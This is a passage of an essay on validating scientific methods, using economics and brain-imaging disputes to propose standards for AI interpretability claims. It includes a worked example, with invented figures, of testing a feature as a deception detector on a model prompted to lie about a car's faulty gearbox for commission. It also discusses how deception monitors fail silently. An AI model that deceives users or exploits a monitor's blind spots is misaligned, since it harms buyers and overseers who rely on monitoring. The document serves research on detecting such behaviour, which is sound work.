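Eleven years later, and 35 years after Birnbaum's theorem, Moore (1997) still reported in *Bayes for Beginners?* that surveys found little use of Bayesian techniques. The main obstacle had been computation. A Bayesian answer requires averaging over every unknown quantity in the model, which was practical only for small problems. Markov chain Monte Carlo solved this by approximating the average with random samples. In *Why isn't Everyone a Bayesian?*, a short introduction to a reprint of Efron's article, Wasserman (2008) credits these methods with the spread of Bayesian analysis through biology, medicine, physics and other fields. He adds that frequentist thinking still dominated statistics, for the reasons Efron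 had given.

Many people ended up using both Bayesian and frequentist methods. In 2013 Efron said he used Bayesian methods when he had genuine prior information, and was otherwise cautious and used frequentist checks. According to *the rise and fall of bayesian statistics* (2025), Bayesian software had matured so much by 2025 that people no longer bothered to advertise their work as Bayesian, although the Bayesian share of statistics had fallen. Gandenberger (2015) notes in *Two Principles of Evidence and Their Implications* that the methods scientists use most still violate the likelihood principle.

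Computing explains the timing much better than the axioms do, since the axioms had been available for decades. The axioms may have kept some statisticians working on Bayesian methods until computers were powerful enough to run them, but few scientists gave up p-values because of them, just as people kept clustering data despite Kleinberg's theorem.

### A known answer in economics

In the 1970s an American programme called National Supported Work gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training and then helped them look for work. The participants included former prisoners, former drug addicts, school dropouts and women on welfare. The organisers assigned places at random, so a simple comparison of later earnings showed the programme's effect. LaLonde estimated that it raised 1978 earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men.

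He then replaced the randomly chosen control group with people from two national surveys, to see whether economists' usual methods could recover these figures without an experiment. This was difficult because men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 for men in the surveys. Regressions that adjusted for such differences often produced large negative estimates of training's effect on earnings. The estimates varied widely between regressions, and tests of how well each one fitted the data gave little help in choosing among them. Models that also predicted who would join the programme came somewhat closer to the experimental figures but were still imprecise.

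According to *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024), James Heckman and Joseph Hotz proposed in 1989 that economists use statistical tests to weed out the worst estimates. The proposal gained little acceptance because many methods passed the tests while relying on different assumptions.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported a success. They had recovered LaLonde's data on men from old tapes, after finding a machine that could read them. Their method used the propensity score,

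*e*(*x*) = Pr(*W* = 1 | *X* = *x*),

where *W* is 1 for people who got the training and *X* lists their age, education, past earnings and so on. They discarded survey members whose scores were lower than any trainee's, then compared trainees with the remaining people who had similar scores. The results were close to the experimental answer. They explained that the method worked because it used only people who were comparable to the trainees.

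They had also changed the sample. Because they needed earnings from 1974 as well as 1975, they kept only 185 of LaLonde's 297 trained men. The experimental effect in this group was $1,794. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later reported that estimates for LaLonde's original sample of men did not match the experiment.

### Right for the wrong reasons?

Imbens and Xu repeated the test with ten methods, some of which use machine learning. The quantity they wanted was the average effect on the people who got the training,

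E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *W* = 1],

where *Y*(1) is what a person would earn with training and *Y*(0) is what the same person would earn without it. Nobody can observe *Y*(0) for a trainee, so every method has to estimate it from untrained people who look similar. This requires overlap, meaning that such people exist. It also requires unconfoundedness: among people with the same *X*, knowing who got the training must tell us nothing more about *Y*(0).

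The table shows results for the men in Dehejia and Wahba's sample. The trimmed samples leave out people with no good counterpart in the other group, and leaving them out also changes the experimental estimate.

| Survey used for comparison | Experimental answer | Estimates without the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | $1,794 | all positive, several close |
| CPS, trimmed | $1,911 | centred on the experimental answer |
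| Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) | $1,794 | from $4 to $2,420 |
| PSID, trimmed | $306 | all negative |

Trimming made the methods agree with one another, but the answer they agreed on was right with only one of the surveys. The errors in the last row could be due to chance, because the trimmed sample is small. In LaLonde's original sample, the estimates for men also mostly agreed with one another and were mostly negative.

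Even the success with the CPS is doubtful. Imbens and Xu ran a placebo test, estimating the training's effect on earnings in 1975, before it began. The true effect is zero, and the experimental data gave an estimate close to that, but with the survey data every method gave a large negative estimate. The test therefore doesn't support the assumption that the methods depend on. It isn't decisive, because it has to leave out 1975 earnings and employment, which the main analysis uses and which may be what makes the groups comparable.

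The methods also estimated effects for men with different characteristics less accurately than they estimated the average effect. Imbens and Xu found that these estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data, but from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the full CPS data. Large errors in both directions had cancelled out in the average, much as attribution scores can add up to the right total when each one is wrong. Imbens and Xu call this combination of men and survey an apparent outlier, and suspect that it gave researchers false confidence. Most later studies of new methods have used it as their benchmark.

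Economists now commonly use propensity scores, checks for overlap and placebo tests, and they pay more attention to how people came to get a treatment. Some studies pass these checks. In data on Massachusetts lottery players that included earnings for the six years before the prize, placebo tests strongly supported the assumption of unconfoundedness. But Imbens and Xu also report that applied researchers still most often model the outcome, typically with the kind of regression that LaLonde criticised.

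### The salmon and the software

A functional MRI scanner divides the brain into tens of thousands of small volumes, called voxels, and records a signal related to blood flow in each. Researchers then test which voxels respond to a task. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that responded to the task.

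The cause was the number of tests. If a researcher tests *m* voxels with no real response and accepts any result with a p-value below α, the expected number of false positives is α*m*. With 50,000 voxels and a threshold of 0.001, that is 50. The already well-known remedy was to divide a 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false positives at 5% or less, but makes real responses harder to detect.

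Many researchers avoided this loss by looking for clusters of neighbouring voxels that were too large to arise by chance. In *Cluster Failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested whether the software calculated that chance correctly. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and ran about three million group analyses with three popular packages, as if the people had been doing a task. Since there was no task, an analysis should have found a cluster only 5% of the time, but in the worst cases it found one up to 70% of the time. The packages used a model in which the similarity between voxels fades faster with distance than it really does, so they underestimated how large a chance cluster could be.

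Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, provide a way to see how much this matters. The strength of a convincing result as evidence is the ratio

Pr(convincing result | real effect) / Pr(convincing result | no effect).

Suppose an analysis finds a cluster in 90% of cases with a real response. If it also finds one in 5% of cases with no response, the ratio of the two rates is 18, and a cluster is fairly strong evidence of a response. If it finds one in 70% of those cases, the ratio is about 1.3, and a cluster is almost no evidence. Null data are valuable because researchers can use them to measure the second rate, which they can't learn by collecting more successes.

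Trying several analyses and reporting the best one has a similar effect. If each analysis has a 2% chance of producing a convincing result by chance alone, there is a 33% chance that at least one of 20 independent analyses will do so, and the ratio falls from 45 to 2.7.

The Eklund paper originally said its results called some 40,000 studies into question. Eklund and colleagues soon withdrew that figure, and Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the setting with the most serious errors. The correction mattered because newspapers had repeated the larger number and the error rate depended heavily on the setting.

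In response, the developers of AFNI, one of the three packages, fixed a bug that Eklund and colleagues had found and added a more realistic model of how voxels resemble one another. Users who updated their software could get better thresholds without following the statistical argument.

It is less clear how much more reliable brain imaging became. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* credits the salmon study with contributing to a wider reassessment of methods in neuroscience, but the problems included small samples and circular analyses, which better thresholds don't fix. A well-known 2020 study found that research groups still reached different results when they used the same data to answer the same question.

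### What changed practice

One plausible account is that practice changes when a method's failure is concrete, a replacement is ready and journals require the replacement. The three disputes support parts of this account.

A concrete failure helped when both sides could recognise it as a failure. Nobody thought the salmon was judging emotions, and few economists would trust a regression over a randomised trial. The difference between Anna's p-value and Ben's is also concrete, but only someone who already accepts the likelihood principle would call it an error. Cox and Berger could cite the same example of optional stopping to support opposite conclusions.

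Before researchers replaced a method they agreed had failed, they also needed an alternative they could use. LaLonde's result was clear in 1986, but Dehejia and Wahba didn't demonstrate an attractive alternative on his data until 1999. Bayesian methods spread once people could compute the answers, and better thresholds for brain scans could reach users through software they already had. SAEs fit this pattern too. When Google DeepMind's researchers made SAEs a lower priority, linear probes and prompting were already available, took little compute and often worked better.

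A convenient replacement can also spread before anyone knows how well it works. Economists adopted propensity scores partly because of a success that later analysis suggested was lucky. Interpretability researchers risk the same mistake if they choose their next tool because it scores best on one benchmark.

The role of journals is harder to judge, because none of these disputes separates the effect of a journal's rules from the effects of better software, training or fashion. Psychology, where reformers introduced registered reports after many findings failed to replicate, would be a better place to look for that effect. Three famous disputes are also a biased sample, because people tend to forget criticisms that changed nothing.

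### Where the comparison with interpretability breaks down

Interpretability researchers have some advantages over economists and neuroscientists. LaLonde could never see what a trained man would have earned without training. With activation patching, a researcher can in effect observe both *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) for the same network, and can repeat the experiment as often as available compute allows.

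Null models also take little work to make and use. A short program can copy a network with random weights, and analysing the copy takes about as much work as analysing the original. But a random network is a less clear-cut null than a dead fish. The salmon had no thoughts about the photographs, but Heap and colleagues found that an untrained language model can respond to particular words. Researchers therefore have to say which structure a null model lacks before they can count a finding as false.

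The more serious difference is that economists agreed on what to estimate. LaLonde's critics disputed his methods and samples, but everyone wanted to know how many dollars the training had added to participants' earnings. Researchers often have no such agreement about explanations. No experiment can determine which of SHAP's two definitions is right until someone decides whether a copied feature should get credit. Likewise, Méloux and colleagues found many working circuits even in a network small enough to search exhaustively.

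Unlimited interventions don't remove this difficulty, because each one shows only what happens after one particular change. Some interpretability tasks fix the quantity in advance, such as finding a planted trojan or detecting harmful prompts in new data. Researchers can settle disputes about those tasks much as LaLonde did, by comparing each method's answer with the known one. When they disagree about what an explanation should include, they are more like Cox and Berger, who knew the same facts about optional stopping and still drew opposite conclusions.

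## Proposed standards for validating interpretability claims

Researchers who can't agree on what an explanation should include could still agree on what evidence a claim needs. In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed rules for that evidence. Some groups wanted statistical tests, while others wanted correct predictions or usable results. An earlier note from Anthropic argues against relying heavily on fixed measures, because a young field may choose the wrong ones.

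### Comparing with a random network

The statistical proposal, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, starts with an experiment on a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, which can't have learned anything about films. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

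A correction for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe is harder to explain away, because words like "awful" remain recognisable in a random network's activations. The proposal is therefore to compare the trained model with random networks instead of with guessing. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on *B* randomised copies and calculates

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1),

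where *k* is the number of copies that score at least as well as the trained model. Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen threshold, even with few copies.

The researchers tried this with 100 random copies. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The researchers also tested how well a probe could predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations. The word vectors that enter the model already explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. Trained layers did somewhat better than random ones, and by the final layers the difference was far larger than chance would explain, so the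 test doesn't reject every result.

Researchers can use other null models to test different things. Randomising one block of layers tests whether that block matters, and shuffling the labels tests whether the probe succeeded by luck. Comparing the model with a partly trained copy can show whether later training added anything.

Null models catch only some mistakes, though. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways for a claim to fail:

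- estimation error: the result changes with the random seed or the data, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for them;
- misspecification: no explanation of the permitted kind fits the model well;
- non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well;
- mismatch: the researcher measured something other than what the claim is about.

Non-identifiability is the hardest to fix, because more data of the same kind won't separate explanations that agree on all of it. To make the problem precise, the paper defines the error of an explanation *e* as

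*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(model's answer to *q*, answer to *q* from *e*)],

where *q* is a question drawn from a chosen distribution, such as "what would the output be if this activation were zero?", and *D* measures how far apart the answers are. If exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest error, the task is identifiable. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case 1 − *L* in which every question is about a swap.

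This requires researchers to say which questions they chose. They can still choose questions that suit a favourite explanation, but readers can see the choice and object to it.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Mismatch may be the most common of the four problems. *Position* sorts claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between questions about correlation, intervention and counterfactuals. For example, if a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is readable from that layer. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will still work against a new jailbreak. A counterfactual question is about one particular case, such as what change would have made the model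 refuse a prompt that had already jailbroken it.

*Position* describes counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strict for a fixed network, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. The paper's open questions include when activation patching answers counterfactual questions.

In a pilot study, *Position* compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. This result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so it measures how many claims could be misunderstood rather than how many are false.

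Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. One neuron seems responsible. In the training data, all the men are doctors and all the doctors are men, so the neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men. Both explanations fit every training example and are reproducible. A sentence about a male nurse would distinguish between them, because the neuron should be inactive if it responds to doctors and active if it responds to men.

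On this view, a good explanation predicts what will happen in untested cases. Few current methods reliably produce such explanations. Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods on whether they were reproducible, falsifiable and predictive, and none got a clear yes on all three. They judged probing reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive. SAEs failed on reproducibility, partly because the concepts an SAE finds depend on its training data. In one case, a refusal feature found with chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text. The ratings are the team's judgements, not measurements, but they identify a specific weakness in each method.

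### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that a preference for small circuits doesn't restore identifiability. Its example is a network that copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, into two components, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. *A* alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does *B* alone. Exchanging the two leaves the network unchanged, so they rank equally under any impartial preference.

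Interventions can distinguish between these circuits. If *X* is 0 and the researcher sets *A* to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit containing only *B* outputs 0 because it doesn't include *A*. Setting *B* to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only *A*, which leaves the circuit with both.

Barez and colleagues propose scores that make this redundancy visible. Necessity is the share of performance that the model loses without a set of components *S*, and sufficiency is the share that remains when only *S* is active:

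necessity = 1 − *M*(without *S*) / *M*(full model),

sufficiency = *M*(only *S*) / *M*(full model).

If *M* is the network's output when *X* is 1, the scores are:

| Circuit | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0 | 1 |
| *B* | 0 | 1 |
| *A* and *B* | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits would pass a test of sufficiency alone, but someone who wanted to disable the behaviour would need the one with both components.

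Necessity and sufficiency belong to one of five dimensions on which Barez and colleagues want researchers to test every method.

| Dimension | What researchers check |
|---|---|
| attribution faithfulness | whether a component's score matches the effect of patching it |
| completeness | how much of the behaviour the identified components account for |
| stability | whether other random seeds, settings and paraphrases give the same finding |
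| causal validity | whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| human interpretability | whether people predict or repair the model better with the explanation |

Researchers would first specify the model and the behaviour, then choose simple baselines, such as random directions, single neurons or a supervised probe. They would report all five dimensions and the method's failures. The main benefit is that researchers couldn't hide a bad result by reporting only the method's best score. But the five scores don't combine into an overall verdict. A method that produces circuit *A* with one seed and circuit *B* with another has poor stability, even if each circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly.

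In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the philosophy of science to choose between competing explanations. Their work is motivated by two studies of the same algorithmic task, by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues, which proposed incompatible mechanisms that both seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to describe real parts of the model and a causal chain through them, and to make predictions that could turn out false. Among explanations that meet these requirements, they prefer those with virtues that tend to accompany truth, most importantly simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary.

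An explanation is hard to vary if small changes to it make it worse. Formally, it is a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. Suppose someone claims that a feature is active when a character lies, then finds exceptions and adds "but not in poems". If stating the exception takes 20 bits and makes the data only eight times as probable, which is worth 3 bits, the addition is an excuse. If it is worth 50 bits, the original explanation was missing something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that SAE explanations are too easy to vary, because researchers can always enlarge the dictionary or let more entries be active.

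Their most promising example is a method called compact proofs. The researcher turns an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. Running the model on every possible input gives the best guarantee, but it takes the most computation and requires no understanding of the model. A good explanation gives a nearly as good guarantee with less computation. The method thus replaces a vague standard, simplicity, with a measurable one, the amount of computation. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for large models.

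In the network with two components, the simpler explanation includes only *A*, while the more complete one includes both *A* and *B*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that researchers have yet to work out which measure of simplicity suits interpretability. Until they do, simplicity is a reasonable way to choose between explanations that pass the same interventions, but a poor reason to ignore an intervention that one of them fails.

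### Can usefulness replace faithfulness?

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field lacks evidence that its findings change what people do. They call a work actionable if it leads someone to make a decision, outside interpretability research, that they would not otherwise have made. They grade this on two scales, concreteness (how precisely the work specifies the action) and validation (how well someone has tested it). A statement that a finding "could inform safety research" ranks near the bottom of both. A study by Schut and colleagues, who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, ranks near the top.

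The strongest argument for this standard is that practical tests are harder to pass with a plausible story alone. Orgad and colleagues object to "grading on a curve", or comparing interpretability methods only with one another. A steering method should also beat prompting and fine-tuning, which a developer would otherwise use.

They would require more of an explanation than that it works. Their criteria for changing a model include faithfulness, success in other settings and leaving unrelated abilities intact. The other proposals give reasons to keep those conditions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a test of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it has no null model and no estimate of uncertainty. *Position* argues that success on a proxy task justifies a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal.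 Its example is the SAE probes that did badly when the data changed.

A highlighted scan could help a radiologist find a tumour even if it falsely explained the model's output by marking an area the model hadn't used. The hospital could go on using such scans as long as it kept measuring its radiologists' accuracy. Similarly, developers could keep using a steering vector that makes a chatbot less flattering, since they and users can see whether the flattery comes back.

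A deception monitor is different because its most serious failures look the same as correct results. When it raises no alarm, the model may be honest or may be deceiving in a way the monitor misses. Researchers can't learn much about which is true from the monitor's record on known lies unless they also know what it responds to. Usefulness can therefore make up for missing faithfulness when people would notice a failure quickly and could tolerate its effects. Many of the uses that most concern safety researchers don't meet those conditions.

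### Room for exploration

Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), compare some interpretability papers to cargo-cult science, Richard Feynman's term for work that imitates the outward forms of science. Researchers may define a number, claim that it measures some interesting property and then measure it very carefully, although nobody has shown that it tracks that property. In Olah and Jermyn's own group, for example, summary statistics made tanh regularisation, a change to dictionary learning, look promising, and the researchers discovered the problem only when they looked at the features themselves.

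They also argue that statistics work best for choosing between a few known hypotheses. A physicist in the 1800s who tested every available theory of why the Sun shines would have missed nuclear fusion. In a field where researchers don't yet know the hypotheses, they may learn more from looking closely at rich data than from a single score.

Olah and Jermyn offer the "signal of structure" as an alternative to significance tests. This is a pattern too complex to be noise or an artefact of measurement. For example, Robert Hooke didn't need error bars when he saw cells through a microscope, and it wouldn't have mattered if he had looked at hundreds of dull samples first.

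It is hard to know where the structure came from. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, where most of the visible structure comes from the image. Similarly, the structure in the features that SAEs find in random transformers may come from the text. Comparing against a random network is often the easiest way to rule out such sources, so it supports the use of structure as evidence more than it competes with it.

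Several other proposals also leave room for exploration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that generates hypotheses instead of testing them. Orgad and colleagues accept the computer scientist David Bau's argument that nobody can predict which curiosity-driven research will prove useful. They ask only that the field track what its findings make possible.

The proposals mostly agree that researchers may explore without passing the tests, but they don't say when exploration ends. Golden Gate Claude was a demonstration, yet it persuaded many people to work on SAEs. Even if a researcher labels a finding exploratory, others may build on it as if it were established. A sensible limit would depend on how people use the finding. Anyone may publish a striking pattern, but whoever first relies on it for a safety audit or a large investment should run the tests or find someone who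 has run them.

### Testing "this feature detects deception"

The following example, with invented figures, shows what the standards would require together. Suppose a researcher finds an SAE feature that is active in several conversations where a language model lies, and wants to claim that the feature detects deception.

The claim needs a precisely defined measure. The researcher tells the model that a used car has a faulty gearbox and that the model earns a commission on each sale. A buyer then asks about the gearbox. The researcher confirms with separate, neutral questions that the model can report the fault, and so counts an answer as deceptive if it denies the fault. The score is the probability that the entry is more active on a random deceptive answer than on a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. The researcher chose the entry from a dictionary of 16,000 using one set of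 conversations, and it scores 0.86 on another set.

For a null model, the researcher randomises the weights of 20 copies of the language model, trains an SAE on each, and picks the best entry in the same way. A random copy can't write coherent answers, so the researcher runs it on the trained model's answers. Its score therefore shows how well an entry can do from the wording alone. If none of the 20 copies reaches 0.86, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, the smallest that 20 copies allow. If one copy reaches it, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095.

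Twenty copies are enough to test one claim at the 5% level, but not to search through several entries. A researcher who tests ten candidate entries and divides the threshold by ten needs a p-value of 0.005 or less, which takes at least 199 copies. Training that many SAEs could take a lot of computing. Shuffling the labels takes far less, but it only checks whether the researcher found the entry by luck. An entry for sales talk could still pass if the model talks differently when it lies.

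As simple baselines, the researcher then trains a linear probe on the same labelled conversations and asks another language model to judge each answer from the text.

Before testing new cases, the researcher writes down the results they expect. If the entry detects deception, it should also be active when the model lies in French or misleads a buyer by leaving out a fault. It should be inactive when the model honestly describes a famous fraud.

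| Conversations | SAE entry | Best random copy | Linear probe | Model reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same kind | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| new kinds | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Suppose the entry detects the French lies, misses the omissions and responds strongly to the honest account of fraud. The researcher could then report that, in this model and at this layer, the entry is more active when the model denies a known fault to a buyer, but also responds to honest discussion of fraud. The researcher should add that the entry misses lies of omission and that a probe trained on the same labels does better.

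The researcher should not claim that the entry causes deception, because they have not changed it and observed the model's behaviour. If removing the entry reduced the share of lies from 40% to 39%, it might be fairly good for detecting lies but useless for controlling them. A large reduction would be evidence that the entry affects lying in these conversations, though another pathway might take over in others.

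Under the practical standard, researchers also consider who would act on the result. Suppose a company uses the linear probe at a threshold that catches 80% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, the probe raises about 11 alarms per 1,000 answers, and about 7% of those alarms are correct. An auditor with time to read the flagged conversations might find that valuable, but a system that blocked every flagged answer would mostly block honest ones.

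### What happened when psychologists changed the rules

Psychology has tried rules of this kind. In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and the method and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

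The share of positive results in ordinary papers is implausibly high. Even if every hypothesis had been true and every study had had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only about 80% of the results would have been positive. Scheel and colleagues think the share is plausibly lower in registered reports because the format reduces selective publication or false positives. But researchers chose which format to use, and they may have sent riskier hypotheses to journals that promised to publish either result. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the 52-point difference the format caused.

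Publishing a plan in advance may not be enough unless the journal also promises to publish the study whatever its results. Researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group, though those studies typically had larger samples.

Interpretability researchers could use registered reports for the deception claim, agreeing on the null models, baselines and new cases beforehand. But a reviewer couldn't easily tell whether the researcher had already seen the answer, because anyone can run an open model in an afternoon, whereas psychologists usually have to recruit people after the journal accepts the plan. It would help if someone else wrote new test conversations after the plan was fixed.

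In 2015 the journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned p-values instead of adding requirements. Ronald Fricker and colleagues later examined the 31 articles it published in 2016 and found several whose conclusions went further than the data would have supported under a significance test. Readers usually couldn't tell, because the articles no longer gave the necessary information. The study covered one journal and had no comparison group, but it suggests that dropping a bad metric may not by itself make researchers more careful.

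### Costs, gaming and enforcement

The proposals differ widely in how much time and computation they require. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several null models need at most one pass through the network, and that researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty. Barez and colleagues admit that testing all five dimensions could take too many resources for large studies. The human experiments are slow, and an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a doctor. A university group might reasonably run a random network and a linear probe for every claim, and save the full set of tests for methods that people plan to rely on.

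Researchers could also game some of the new scores. Barez and colleagues measure specificity by dividing an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If the effect is 0.6 on the target and 0.1 on each control, specificity is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, with two controls and 0.6/2, or 0.3, with 14. A researcher could therefore raise the score by using fewer controls, or keep it near 1 by choosing controls that the intervention was unlikely to affect. Barez and colleagues ask for relevant controls, but someone still has to judge which ones are relevant.

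Even a fair test can become less informative once developers use it to select methods. If they select for catching lies about gearboxes, they will get methods that are good at catching those lies, but future models may deceive in other ways. Google DeepMind's proxy tasks carry the same risk. Keeping some test cases secret and replacing them regularly slows this problem, but nobody can take test cases from models that don't exist yet.

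It is unclear who would enforce these standards. Orgad and colleagues say that conferences accept interpretability papers for new methods alone, and that reviewers may dismiss applications as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who judged the work insufficiently actionable. Barez co-wrote the Orgad paper, the Lee paper and the survey with the five dimensions, so the agreement among the three doesn't show that the field as a whole has accepted these standards.

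Conferences also don't control what appears in blog posts or on company websites. Barez and colleagues mention a call by Lan and co-workers for a shared platform to track and audit claims across papers. Such a platform could include blog posts, but the discussion is still mostly conceptual. Funders have more immediate power because they could pay for null models and replications and make them a condition of a grant.

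For open models, a sceptical reader can run the missing test and publish the result. Most interpretability methods need a model's weights, so outsiders can't do this for closed models, which are the subject of many audits. If a company reports that a tool did or didn't find deception in a closed model, outsiders can check the claim properly only if the company lets an independent auditor run the tool on the model, on randomised copies of it and on test cases the company hasn't seen.
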